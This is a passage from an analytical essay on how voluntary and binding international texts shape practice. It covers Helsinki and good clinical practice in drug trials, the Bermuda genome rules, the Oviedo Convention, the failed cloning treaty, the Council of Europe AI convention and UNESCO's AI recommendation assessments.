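Regulators also have a more detailed standard, good clinical practice. In 1996 the authorities and drug industries of the United States, the European Union and Japan agreed on a common guideline, ICH E6, so that each regulator could accept data from trials in the others' territory. The first principle of the current version, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (European Medicines Agency, 2026), is that trials should follow the ethical principles that "have their origin in the Declaration of Helsinki". Under its practical rules, an ethics committee should have at least five members, including one from outside medical science and one independent of the institution, and nobody with a stake in the trial may vote.

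The main part of this version took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical practice* gives January 2027 as the date for an annex on newer trial designs. The FDA published the main part in September 2025. Bieze (2025) notes in *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)* that FDA guidance is not legally binding. But a company that departs from it has to justify the departure to the agency that decides whether it can sell its drug.

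Funders can stop a study even earlier. With some exceptions, American federal agencies may not pay for research on people unless an ethics committee has approved it. Those rules draw more on the Belmont Report than on Helsinki. That may be why Belmont was so well known in Kenya and South Africa, where American money pays for much of the medical research.

Journals come last and are the most explicit about Helsinki. In its rule *Protection of Research Participants*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) states that research on people should follow Helsinki "as revised in 2024". Authors should also have sought approval from an independent committee and be ready to show the documents.

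| Gatekeeper | What it can withhold | What it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee | Permission to enrol participants, or to continue | National rules, many of them based on Helsinki |
| Funder | The grant | National rules and its own conditions |
| Drug regulator | Acceptance of the data, and so approval of the drug | Good clinical practice |
| Journal | Publication | Helsinki by name |

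### One trial from protocol to publication

Suppose a European company wants to test a malaria drug at a Kenyan hospital and then sell it in Europe and the United States. It writes a protocol, the detailed plan of the trial, and enters the trial in a public register. Journals require registration by the time the first participant enrols. Enago's *ICMJE 2026 Revised Recommendations* reports that the editors reaffirmed this rule in January 2026.

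The hospital's ethics committee receives the protocol, the consent form, any advertisements for participants, the plans for paying them and the lead doctor's CV. It might ask for a plainer account of the side effects, or a smaller payment if the proposed one would tempt poor patients to take a risk they would otherwise refuse. Under good clinical practice, the hospital may not enrol anyone until the committee approves the trial in writing. The company also needs a Kenyan research licence, and the 2024 version of Helsinki calls for approval by a committee in the sponsor's country as well.

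Once the trial is under way, the committee reviews it again at intervals that depend on the risk, and can suspend or withdraw its approval. If the doctors want to change the protocol, they have to ask the committee first, unless they need to remove an immediate danger or the change is purely administrative.

When the company applies for US approval, it has to show that the trial followed good clinical practice. FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008) lists eleven kinds of information for a foreign trial of this type, including a summary of the ethics committee's decision, how the doctors obtained consent and what incentives they offered. The agency must also be able to check the data by inspecting the site. If the trial doesn't meet these requirements, the FDA will still examine the results for signs that the drug is unsafe, but it will not accept them as support for approval, and the company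 could lose years of work.

Finally, the doctors submit a paper. *Publishing Human Studies Ethically and Responsibly*, from the publisher MDPI, gives authors a model sentence stating that the study followed Helsinki and naming the committee, project code and approval date. If editors doubt that a study complied, the authors have to explain themselves and show that the committee explicitly approved the doubtful part. The editors can still reject the paper.

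Doctors who conduct research may never have read the Declaration of Helsinki, but they follow much of it because at each stage someone asks for proof of compliance before letting them continue.

### Approval on paper

Most of that proof is paperwork. Regulators and journals rely heavily on the ethics committee's approval, so a worthless approval can get past every later check. The FDA originally proposed that companies send it the names and qualifications of the committee's members, but after consultation it let them keep this information on file instead. It inspects sites only "if necessary", and it does not require the host country to have approved the committee. Journals usually see even less, often just a sentence like MDPI's.

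This may have happened in Pfizer's 1996 meningitis trial in Kano. The families of children in the trial alleged in an American court that hospital officials had backdated the approval letter and that the hospital had no ethics committee at the time of the trial. The parties settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. In China, an ethics committee failed to stop He Jiankui from creating gene-edited babies. No journal published his paper on the twins, but they had already been born.

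Assessors should therefore not use the number of approved studies, or of papers that mention Helsinki, to measure how researchers treat participants.

### The regulator that dropped Helsinki

The FDA updated its regulation to a newer version of the Declaration of Helsinki in 1981 and again in 1991, when it adopted the 1989 version. The WMA kept revising the declaration, but the FDA did not adopt the later versions.

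The main dispute was over placebos. In the 1990s, researchers in several poor countries gave placebos to some pregnant women with HIV, although doctors already knew of a drug treatment that protected babies from infection. The researchers argued that this treatment was too expensive and complicated for those countries, and that they needed to know whether a shorter course was better than nothing. Critics replied that the same trial would have been unacceptable in the United States. In 2000 the WMA adopted strict rules. Under paragraph 29 of the new version, researchers should compare a new treatment with the best existing one, and could use placebos where no proven treatment existed. Under paragraph 30, every participant should have access to the best treatment identified by the study after it ended.

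The FDA rejected paragraphs 29 and 30. It thought paragraph 29 conflicted with the American legal standard for showing that a drug works, and that paragraph 30 raised questions of health policy outside its remit. It also objected in principle to relying on a text that an outside body could change at any time. In April 2008 it removed Helsinki from the regulation and required good clinical practice instead, effective that October.

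The consumer group Public Citizen had fought the proposal, and its *Letter Urging FDA Not to Undermine the Declaration of Helsinki* describes undermining the declaration as a long-held goal of the FDA. Other commenters pointed out that trials could comply with both standards, and that the good clinical practice guideline omitted conflicts of interest and the duty to publish results, both of which Helsinki covered. The FDA answered that it had separate rules on conflicts of interest, and that a 2007 law dealt with disclosing some results.

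The practical loss was probably modest. The new regulation still requires informed consent and review by an independent committee, and it applies to only a minority of studies, according to FDA Law Blog's *Fighting Back Against “The Constant Gardener” Perception*. But participants lost a standard whose newer versions were stricter on placebos and post-trial treatment than the FDA wanted. Helsinki had force in American drug approval only as long as the FDA agreed with it. Brazil's omission of the 2008 version, by contrast, favored stricter protection, because that version was more permissive on placebos.

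The 2024 revision took 30 months, according to WMA's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community* (2024), and 110 organisations and other partners commented on the drafts. The new text refers to research "participants" instead of "subjects". It still allows placebos where a proven treatment exists, if there are compelling scientific reasons and no added risk of serious harm. Journal editors have already updated their rule. The good clinical practice guideline needed no change because it refers to Helsinki's principles without naming a version. The FDA has not put Helsinki back into its regulation. Writing from the agency's point of view in *Recent Updates to the Declaration of Helsinki*, Califf, Meeker-O'Connell and colleagues (2025) praise it as an ethical code with a different role from the regulations.

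### Does adoption by states add force?

UNESCO's defenders think its declarations should carry more weight than a professional code because governments adopted them. These defenders include Henk ten Have, who ran UNESCO's ethics division in the years after 2003, the Norwegian bioethicist Jan Helge Solbakk and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno. *Human Dignity and Human Rights as a Common Ground* (Andorno, 2009) calls the 2005 declaration "a legal, not merely an ethical document". *Symposium Report* (James, 2007), a collection that opens with a speech by Solbakk, describes the declaration as the first text in which member states committed themselves to the fundamental principles of bioethics.

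The legal argument has some merit, because a declaration can become binding as customary international law if states generally follow it and believe the law requires them to. The usual example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. But the states that negotiated the 2005 declaration removed its reporting provision because the text was not supposed to bind them, so it is hard to argue that they felt legally obliged to follow it.

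Helsinki has had at least as much influence in court as UNESCO's 2005 declaration. In 2009 an American appeals court let the Kano families' case against Pfizer go ahead because it found that customary international law forbids medical experiments on people without their consent. The judges relied on the UN covenant on civil and political rights, the Nuremberg Code (the principles that American judges set out in 1947 at the trial of Nazi doctors) and Helsinki, which they credited with prompting many states to legislate. They also cited the UNESCO declaration as further support. A declaration's adoption by states therefore carried some weight, but it was not decisive.

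A second, political argument is that a government should find it harder to ignore a text that it has adopted itself. The FDA's decision to drop Helsinki is a good test, because the United States had joined the consensus on UNESCO's 2005 declaration two and a half years earlier. When the agency defended the decision, it cited the Belmont Report and the CIOMS guidelines as examples of other important ethical guidelines. This was a good occasion to mention UNESCO's declaration, but the agency chose two texts that no assembly of states had adopted.

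The defenders have a stronger case on subjects that doctors do not control. Whether patients can keep taking a drug after a trial depends partly on health budgets, and the FDA reasonably called this a matter of health policy. Promises on such subjects should come from governments, and the 2005 declaration contains some. That is a good reason for states to write a declaration, but it gives nobody the power to enforce one.

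Critics of the 2005 declaration had other complaints. Ashcroft found the draft vague, thought that some points merely simplified Helsinki, and traced its stronger statements to existing guidelines. Others objected that few bioethicists had taken part. The replies are that governments would not have accepted precise wording on so many subjects, that repeating a principle gives it the backing of states, and that UNESCO's expert committee prepared the early drafts. UNESCO also never expected the declaration to be enough by itself. *UNESCO adopts Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights* (UN News, 2005) says that states still have to create their own legal texts.

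Doctors wrote the Declaration of Helsinki, and regulators and drug companies wrote the good clinical practice guideline. They had an advantage over UNESCO's drafters because they or their colleagues would be applying the text. Vague wording in UNESCO's declarations cannot be the main reason that researchers use Helsinki instead. The FDA complained that Helsinki, too, gave no guidance on how to ensure that trials were properly run, and regulators wrote those details themselves. A shortage of bioethicists among UNESCO's drafters cannot be the main reason either, since bioethicists did not write Helsinki or the guideline.

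The bigger problem was that UNESCO's 2005 declaration duplicated existing standards. Ethics committees, regulators and journals already had standards on consent and review, and UNESCO gave them no reason to switch.

### The Bermuda rules

A voluntary text also changed practice in genome research, mainly through the efforts of funders. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda to plan the next stage of the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA. Until then, according to UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*, successful researchers normally kept their data to themselves for as long as they could. At the meeting, the British biologist John Sulston wrote on a whiteboard that large laboratories should automatically release any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters,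 preferably every day.

*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) shows from the transcript and interviews that the rule started with weak backing. The participants approved it by a show of hands, voting as individuals, and most had no authority to commit their institutions. Maynard Olson, a leading American geneticist who boycotted the meeting, doubted that even a majority had really supported it.

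Within months, however, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and the genome centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had made rapid data release a condition of their sequencing grants. Together with the US Department of Energy, they paid for more than 90% of the initial sequencing (Cook-Deegan and McGuire, 2017, *Moving beyond Bermuda*).

Germany's research ministry had a conflicting policy. It let scientists keep their data confidential for up to six months, and then gave a group of German drug companies three months of privileged access. In March 1997 the heads of the two American programmes wrote to the ministry that, if this continued, Germany would by definition not be taking part in the Human Genome Project. A leading German sequencing scientist also threatened to turn down his grant of nearly 20 million marks. By early 1998 the ministry had lifted the policy for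 its sequencing laboratories, which were the ones the threat of exclusion concerned, but it kept the policy until 2004 for the other laboratories in its genome programme.

Japan received a similar letter in 1998 and let its scientists comply under an unwritten understanding. China had to accept daily release to join the project in 1999.

Germany also joined in adopting UNESCO's 1997 genome declaration, which has a clause against financial gain from the genome in its natural state. But the project's funders were the ones who got the German data released.

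Even with this backing, compliance was uneven. Some laboratories were still releasing data only every three months in 1997, and Cook-Deegan and McGuire write that the rules were "never fully enforced". The NIH could discourage patents on raw sequence but not forbid them, because American law lets grant recipients patent their inventions. The arrangement would also be hard to repeat, because much genetic data now comes from clinical and commercial laboratories, and research funders have little leverage over companies that don't need their grants. Some of these laboratories, such as Myriad Genetics, keep their results as trade secrets.

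### Who can refuse what

Helsinki and the Bermuda rules suggest testing any voluntary text by asking whether a particular body can refuse something that people need if they ignore the text. For example, a hospital committee can refuse permission to enrol patients. If the only consequence is that governments will be embarrassed, the text will probably have little effect on practice.

Most provisions of UNESCO's bioethics declarations, such as the article on consent, give nobody a way to withhold benefits from a government that ignores them. National bioethics committees are the exception, because countries needed one to get UNESCO's training and a seat at its meetings.

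An agreement can pass this test and still fail, because the gatekeeper may stop agreeing with the text, as the FDA did, or may be unable to tell real compliance from a letter on file. The test also predicts legislation less well than practice. Mexico copied UNESCO's wording into its health law even though nobody could have refused it anything for leaving the wording out.

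## Whether binding treaties did better

The weak record of UNESCO's declarations counts against them only if a binding treaty would have achieved more. The two approaches can be compared fairly directly, because Europe has had a binding bioethics treaty for almost 30 years.

### The Oviedo Convention

In April 1997, seven months before UNESCO adopted the genome declaration, governments began signing the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) in Oviedo, Spain. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.

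The Oviedo Convention covers much the same subjects as UNESCO's declarations, but some of its rules are far stricter. Article 13 bans any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants, but the genome declaration does not. Article 12 limits tests that predict genetic disease to health purposes, so an insurer may not demand one to set a premium. Article 18 forbids creating human embryos for research. Countries that join must also let their courts stop violations at short notice, and provide for compensation and penalties.

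By 14 November 2025, 31 states had ratified the convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Six more had signed it but not ratified it, including Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Nine current members of the Council had never signed, including Germany and the United Kingdom. The United States, Canada and Japan could also have joined, but none signed.

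The usual explanation is that Britain found the treaty too strict and Germany found it too lax. British law has let scientists create embryos for research under licence since 1990, a practice Article 18 would have ended. German critics objected mainly to Article 17, which in exceptional cases lets researchers enrol people who cannot consent, even if the study will not benefit them directly. Loosening Article 18 for Britain would have made the treaty even less acceptable in Germany, where the law on embryos is among the strictest in Europe. UNESCO's negotiators could avoid such disputes more easily. They left stem cell research, gene therapy and sex selection out of the 2005 bioethics declaration, as Langlois (2017) points out in *The global governance of human cloning*.

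The clearest sign that the convention changed national law comes from Spain, where it took effect in January 2000. In 2002 the Spanish parliament passed a law on patients' rights. In the preamble, legislators stressed the convention's importance because, unlike earlier international declarations, it binds the states that join. Spanish patients already had a right to informed consent under a 1986 law. The new law added a right to leave written instructions for a time when the patient can no longer decide, and Article 9 of the convention requires doctors to take such wishes into account. It is hard to find a law with as much evidence linking it to a UNESCO declaration.

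Elsewhere the treaty did not change existing law. A state that joins may exempt itself from a provision that conflicts with a law it already has, and six states did so. The convention lets doctors take bone marrow from a child only for a brother or sister, but Denmark, Norway and Croatia kept laws that also allowed it for a parent. Armenia, which ratified in October 2025, kept a law that lets a family with three children of the same sex use assisted reproduction to choose the sex of the next. Switzerland claimed one of its exemptions only until a revision of its civil code came into force.

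These reservations are useful to an assessor because government lawyers had to compare national law with the treaty to write them. The other 25 parties made none. Some presumably complied already, while others may have changed their laws first or may not have looked closely. Nobody seems to have checked which explanation applies to which party.

In many European countries, a ratified treaty becomes part of national law, but a declaration cannot. Treaty rules are also harder to change. When the Council of Europe's bioethics committee re-examined Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention in 2021, it kept the ban on heritable genome editing. South Africa's ethics council, by contrast, withdrew the section of its guidelines on heritable editing within about 14 months.

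Enforcement is much weaker. Nobody can bring a complaint under the convention to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court may only give advisory opinions on what the text means, at the request of a government or of the committee. The committee made the first such request in December 2019, about treating people with mental disorders against their will, and in September 2021 the Court decided that the questions were outside its competence. The committee can draft additional protocols, but it does not carry out inspections. Parties don't have to report regularly and must explain how their law implements the convention only if the Council's Secretary General asks. On paper, states have to report more to UNESCO on a non-binding recommendation than to the Council of Europe on this treaty.

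Judges do consult the convention in other cases. The European Court referred to it in 2004 in a complaint against the United Kingdom, which had never signed it. Italy's highest appeals court used it as a guide in a 2007 case about withdrawing life support, although Italy had not completed its ratification. In both cases the convention served as guidance, much as UNESCO's declaration did in the Bolivian sterilisation case, and its binding force made no difference.

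### Who ratifies

Comparing the laws of parties and non-parties is a poor way to measure what a treaty achieved. States that already do what a treaty requires have little to change, so they are the most likely to join, which is known as the selection problem. Suppose 27 of 30 parties ban a practice, compared with 8 of 16 non-parties. The treaty appears to have raised the share from 50% to 90%. But if 25 of the 30 parties had the ban before the treaty existed, the treaty can account for at most two of the bans.

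Such a comparison can also make the convention look less effective than it was. Germany, which banned germ-line changes in 1990, would count as a non-party with a ban.

Comparing each state with its own past is better, though the ratification date can mislead. France signed the convention the day it opened for signature and ratified it in December 2011, more than 14 years later. It had already banned germ-line changes in 1994, so the convention cannot be the reason for the ban. Another state might amend its law in order to ratify, in which case the treaty's effect comes before ratification. An assessor should therefore examine the years between signature and ratification, and ask the drafters why they amended the law when they did.

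Researchers can compare states that joined a treaty with states that did not, which they can hardly do for a declaration that almost every state adopted. But states choose whether to join a treaty, so differences between the two groups may have other causes.

### The cloning treaty that states could not agree on

Reproductive cloning should have been an easy subject for a worldwide treaty. Every country agreed that it should be banned, according to *Variations and voids*, a 2004 survey of cloning law. At the request of France and Germany, the UN General Assembly set up a committee in December 2001 to consider a convention.

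The dispute was over cloning embryos for research, which scientists hoped would provide tissue for transplants. France and Germany wanted to ban reproductive cloning and leave research cloning for later. Spain and the United States wanted to ban both, and Costa Rica proposed that states make both a crime. Supporters of a total ban feared that a narrower one would imply approval of research cloning, while governments that wanted the research could not accept a total ban. In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to recommend postponing the decision for two years.

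The Assembly then settled for a declaration, which it adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. The text calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Governments that object to research cloning can read this as a total ban, while those that favour it can say that their research is compatible with human dignity and the protection of life. The Council of Europe did somewhat better with a narrow ban in a protocol to the Oviedo Convention, but by Langlois's count only 23 of the Council's then 47 members had ratified it.

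In 2008, UNESCO's Director-General asked the International Bioethics Committee to consider a convention on cloning. That September, the committee's working group recommended a binding ban on reproductive cloning. After a cool reception, it decided in June 2009 that a new text would be premature and recommended more discussion. In 2010 it returned to the idea of a convention or a moratorium.

Langlois sat in on the 2010 and 2011 meetings. The American delegation was puzzled that a convention was being discussed again, and Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were. One expert asked why the two countries thought a treaty premature in 2010 when they had thought it timely in 2001. Some developing countries did want a convention. The public session on cloning in 2011 lasted little more than an hour. That year the experts declined to adopt the working group's final statement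 because by then they disagreed among themselves. Some wanted a vote, but the chair refused because the committee had always worked by consensus, which gave every member a veto.

UNESCO's independent experts can only recommend a treaty, and the states decide whether to negotiate one. The states expected the quarrel over embryos to start again. UNESCO also couldn't settle for a declaration, its usual compromise, because the UN already had one on cloning. Langlois adds that governments had grown tired of treaties in general, and that Germany, which had proposed the original treaty, was now looking for less rigid methods.

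But the quarrel over embryos only partly explains the lack of a cloning treaty. In 2015 the experts put a binding ban on reproductive cloning first in their list of actions for governments, and the states' own committee had called the draft report "pertinent and timely". Even so, UNESCO's programme for the next two years did not mention cloning, and no worldwide treaty has followed. Probably no influential government felt it needed one. Dozens of countries already had a ban, and nobody was known to have cloned a human being. Countries without their own laws stood to gain most from a treaty, but they could get much of the benefit by copying another country's statute.

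### The Framework Convention on AI

On 5 September 2024 in Vilnius, the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature the first binding international treaty devoted to AI. Parties must ensure that public authorities use AI in ways that are consistent with human rights and do not undermine democracy or the rule of law. They must also assess the risks of AI systems, provide remedies for people when the use of AI violates their rights, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Most of these duties are very general, and each government chooses how to meet them.

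Private companies build most AI systems, but the treaty is more lenient towards them unless they are acting for a public authority. Each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to companies or address the risks they create through "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three of these declarations. Norway will apply the principles to companies, and Ukraine will take other measures. The European Union will apply the principles through its AI Act, a regulation that dates from June 2024, almost three months before the treaty opened for signature. The Union was the first to ratify, and its commitment on private companies is a clear example of the selection problem, because its own law already required what it undertook to do.

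The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet in use is mostly exempt. The treaty could therefore exclude a weapon that selects targets, an intelligence agency's surveillance software and a model still inside a company's laboratory. During the negotiations, the campaign group CAIDP complained that civil society organisations could not take an active part in the drafting committee.

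The treaty has had 21 signatories since Albania signed in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only two have ratified it. The European Union did so on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). The Council of Europe's list for November shows no further ratification.

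The treaty is therefore not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and would take effect just over three months after meeting both conditions. The European Union counts towards the five but is not a Council member, so at least two of the next three ratifications must come from members. Even if all three arrived in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until April 2027. The likely candidates are the 14 members that have signed but not ratified, none of which is an EU country. The Oviedo Convention had four ratifications at the same age and came into force five months later.

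Once in force, the AI treaty will have better reporting than the Oviedo Convention, though it gives no role to a court.

| | UNESCO recommendation | Oviedo Convention | AI convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to carry out the content | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reports from states | Regular | Only on request | Regular, the first within two years of joining |
| Role of a court | None | Advisory opinions | None |
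| Exemptions for existing national law | Not needed | Allowed | Not allowed, except for a clause on federal states |
| In force | Adopted in 2021 (AI) | Since December 1999 | Not yet |

### A step towards a treaty, or a substitute

Supporters of non-binding texts often present them as a step towards a treaty. They argue that once governments are used to the principles and agree on the vocabulary, a binding version is easier to accept. The standard example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which led to two binding covenants in 1966. UNESCO moved faster on cultural diversity, adopting a declaration in 2001 and a convention on 20 October 2005, the day after it adopted the bioethics declaration. Non-binding texts can also supply a treaty's wording. The AI convention's definition of an AI system comes almost word for word from the non-binding AI principles of the OECD, a group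 of mostly rich countries.

Sceptics reply that a declaration lets governments say they have dealt with a problem, and so reduces the pressure for a treaty. Some governments want that result, as the American delegation did in the 2005 talks. UNESCO's three declarations have not led to a worldwide treaty in 29 years.

The cloning case gives little support to the sceptics, who need to show that there would have been a treaty without the declaration. Treaty talks at the UN had already failed when the General Assembly turned to a declaration. The declaration may have made a second attempt less likely, but the larger obstacle was the disagreement over embryos, which predated it.

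Langlois suggests that UNESCO could make progress without settling the question, through workshops, exchanges of national laws and public pledges by governments. One of her models is the Paris Agreement on climate change, in which each state sets its own target. But that agreement is a treaty, and it requires states to report on their progress. Negotiators removed that duty from the 2005 bioethics declaration.

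The convention on cultural diversity suggests that bioethics lacked governments with a strong reason to want a treaty. France and Canada campaigned for the convention to protect subsidies and quotas for their own films and music from trade agreements. Those agreements were binding, so a declaration would have been little use against them. The United States voted against the convention, but 148 states voted for it. In bioethics, a government that wanted to ban cloning or require informed consent could do so at home, whatever other countries did, so it had much less reason to spend years negotiating a treaty.

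## What states have done under the 2021 AI recommendation

UNESCO modelled its AI recommendation partly on its bioethics work. Its bioethics section supported the experts who wrote the draft. The draft's first objective was a framework "to guide States in the formulation of their legislation, policies or other instruments", the same words used in the first aim of the 2005 bioethics declaration.

UNESCO has followed up on the AI recommendation much more energetically than it did on its bioethics declarations. It had its main tools ready 13 months after the vote, raised money from outside donors, and by November 2025 was working on assessments in more than 70 countries. By comparison, its bioethics programme had helped 17 countries set up committees in about ten years. But an assessment only describes a country, and there is far less evidence that countries changed anything after being assessed.

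### Who took part in the drafting

UNESCO appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020. They met online because of the pandemic and wrote a first draft of the recommendation in about six weeks. From June to August, UNESCO collected more than 800 responses through a public website and consulted about 1,000 more people in regional meetings and workshops. The respondents and participants made over 50,000 comments in total. The experts had little time to weigh each one, since they had a revised draft by early September.

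Governments were less involved than the public. Only 48 states sent written comments. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), 130 experts from 70 countries then attended the informal talks that settled most of the wording. More than 120 states therefore had nobody at these talks who could take the AI text home and explain it. In Kenya and South Africa, the earlier bioethics declarations had an effect only where a well-placed official wanted to use them.

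When Russia objected to the planned assessments, UNESCO's assistant director-general for the social and human sciences replied that the organisation had a strong track record of helping interested states apply its earlier texts. UNESCO's evaluators had not been able to confirm this for bioethics.

### The readiness assessment

The readiness assessment is the tool UNESCO has used most. UNESCO launched it in Prague on 13 December 2022, together with the ethical impact assessment. UNESCO explained that countries need different kinds of help because they are at different stages with AI and their governments' capacities differ widely. *Readiness assessment methodology* describes how UNESCO staff turned the recommendation's themes into indicators, with guidance from a high-level group of outside experts.

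An assessment begins when a government agrees to one. UNESCO and the government divide the work, and a local firm or research group often does much of it. In Chile, UNESCO worked for a year with the government and Foresight Consultancy. In Ukraine, the consultancy PMCG is involved, and its *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine* describes an opening event where the organisers presented the timetable and began talks with the interested parties. The team then answers the questionnaire, holds a national consultation with AI specialists and others, and writes a report that describes the country and recommends policies.

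The questions fall under five headings. UNESCO (2025) gave examples of the teams' findings in a submission to a UN commission on science and technology.

| Heading | Example of a finding |
|---|---|
| Legal | Chile's ministries lacked clear coordination on the quality and sharing of data |
| Social and cultural | Women made up fewer than 30% of science and technology students in Senegal |
| Scientific and educational | 15% of South Africans had basic computer skills, against a world average of about 44% |
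| Economic | Indonesia spent 0.2% of its GDP on research and development |
| Technical | Internet connectivity in Kenya was 17% in rural areas and 44% in urban ones |

Most of these findings describe a country's resources. They can help a minister plan a budget, but they don't show whether the government follows the recommendation. A country with fast internet everywhere and plenty of engineers could be readier for AI than Senegal but further from compliance, because it also runs a system of mass surveillance that paragraph 26 rules out.

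The Chilean findings are closer to a test of implementation, because an assessor could return in five years and check whether Chile had filled the gaps the team found. The team found no policies on AI and the environment, although the recommendation devotes a whole policy area to it. It also found little information on how technology affects children, women and sexual minorities.

The main advantage of the readiness assessments over anything UNESCO did for bioethics is that they record a starting point. Langlois had to record her own in Kenya and South Africa, and for most countries nobody did. But a starting point is useful only if someone later compares it with a new assessment. UNESCO intended the method to show a country's position "at specific moments" in its development, which implies more than one assessment, yet no country seems to have published a second as of December 2026.

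The reports also share a weakness with the culture programme, which is that each government helps to write the description of itself. UNESCO relies on publication, consultation and peer review to keep the reports accurate, and it held a peer review at its 2025 forum on AI ethics. These safeguards help, but a reviewer at an international forum is unlikely to know whether a ministry in another country enforces its own rules.

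### The ethical impact assessment

The second tool is for assessing a single AI system, and UNESCO designed it mainly for public bodies that are thinking of buying or using one. The first questions are about what the system is for and whether the task needs AI at all. Later questions go through each of the recommendation's principles, such as fairness, privacy and human oversight, and cover what could go wrong and who would deal with it.

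Suppose a welfare ministry wants software that picks out benefit claims to check for fraud. Officials would first have to explain why random checks or simpler rules wouldn't do. They would identify the people affected, including honest claimants whose payments might stop during an inquiry, and consult some of them. They would look at whether the data came from past investigations that concentrated on particular neighbourhoods, since the software would probably learn to do the same. They would name the official who can overrule the software and explain how a claimant can appeal.

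Completing UNESCO's questionnaire resembles a research ethics committee's review of a drug trial, except that nobody has to approve the result. A hospital cannot enrol patients until its committee agrees, but a ministry can complete the questionnaire, discover a serious problem and buy the software anyway. A government could fix this fairly easily by refusing to pay for any system without a satisfactory assessment. The recommendation includes a step towards this, since it calls for states to introduce a regulatory framework on impact assessments, but the questionnaire cannot create that framework.

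### The observatory and the expert networks

UNESCO publishes results through its Global AI Ethics and Governance Observatory. The observatory is to host analytical work from all participating countries, according to *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024*, a catalogue of UN projects from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Malta's digital innovation authority, MDIA, says the observatory has two main parts. Experts contribute research and policy advice to a "lab", while a separate hub holds country profiles and figures on national AI strategies, reported incidents, private investment and patents.

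Figures on patents and investment measure how much AI a country has, so, like the figures on internet access, they don't help in judging compliance. The country profiles could help, but their value will depend on whether UNESCO keeps them up to date. Its record on this is poor, because its staff stopped actively maintaining the bioethics observatory about eight years after launching the observatory's first databases. It therefore helps to check first when UNESCO last updated a profile.

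UNESCO is also setting up a network called AI Ethics Experts without Borders, with money from the European Commission. Similar networks gave the bioethics programme cheap trainers, but many of the people UNESCO's evaluators later interviewed about the programme's success also came from those networks. Evaluators of the AI work could avoid this mistake by interviewing officials and software buyers instead.

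### The reports that states owed

States have a duty to report on how they apply a UNESCO recommendation, which they never had for the 2005 bioethics declaration. The first reports on the AI recommendation were due around the 2025 General Conference, which met in Samarkand from 30 October to 13 November (Permanent Delegation of Germany to UNESCO, *Review of the 43rd UNESCO General Conference in Samarkand*, 2025). These reports should have been the first systematic evidence of what governments had done.

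UNESCO does not seem to have published the result as of December 2026. There is no public figure for how many states reported on the AI recommendation, no summary of what they said and no account of who checked it. A report may well exist among the documents of UNESCO's governing bodies. If so, it has had very little publicity, even though UNESCO promotes the recommendation as a global standard.

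UNESCO's recommendation on open science is a natural comparison, since the General Conference adopted it at the same session in 2021. UNESCO's *A step towards global open science monitoring* (2025) counts 77 countries that had reported by June 2025. According to Japan's National Diet Library (2025), UNESCO put a consolidated report online in time for the autumn meetings, with a fuller analysis to follow in early 2026. UNESCO can therefore run a round of country reporting and publish the results within four years of adopting a recommendation.

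Seventy-seven states, about 40% of the membership, had submitted reports, though all had a duty to do so. In these reports, governments described their own work. Some mentioned better coordination and new national platforms, while others complained of low awareness and fragmented systems. The complaints are probably more reliable, since a government has little reason to invent them.

If UNESCO does release a figure for AI, something like 77 would be an ordinary result. An assessor should ask for the individual reports as well as the total, to see whether each one lists a law with its date and number, which would take an afternoon to check, or only a commitment to ethical AI, which can't be checked.

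### What the published numbers count

Without state reports, most descriptions of the recommendation's progress cite counts of the countries UNESCO has worked with. These counts have risen steadily, but they measure different things.

| Figure | When | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 countries | Launch of Chile's report | Ongoing UNESCO work on readiness |
| 60 states | 2024 | States UNESCO was helping to put the principles into laws and policies |
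| Over 70 countries | November 2025 | Countries where a readiness assessment was "being implemented" |
| 18 countries | November 2025 | Countries in a European-funded project to pilot both tools |

The second figure is the easiest to misread. UNESCO wrote that it had assisted 60 states in integrating the principles into national legislation and policies. This is much more likely to be roughly the number of countries with an assessment planned or under way than the number with new laws, since it falls between the figures before and after it.

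The third figure has a similar problem. Chile has a finished report with recommendations. At the time of the event PMCG describes, Ukraine had a timetable and a list of people to consult. Both would count as countries where an assessment was being implemented. UNESCO would give a clearer picture if it published separate counts of assessments begun, reports finished, and recommendations that a government has carried out, which is the only one of the three that measures change.

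The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs its own studies of countries' readiness for AI. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) counts 26 completed between 2024 and July 2026, with ten more under way. The UNDP and UNESCO totals can't be added together, because a country may have had both kinds of study. The two agencies also work on each other's projects to some extent. For instance, UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) begins from UNESCO's recommendation.

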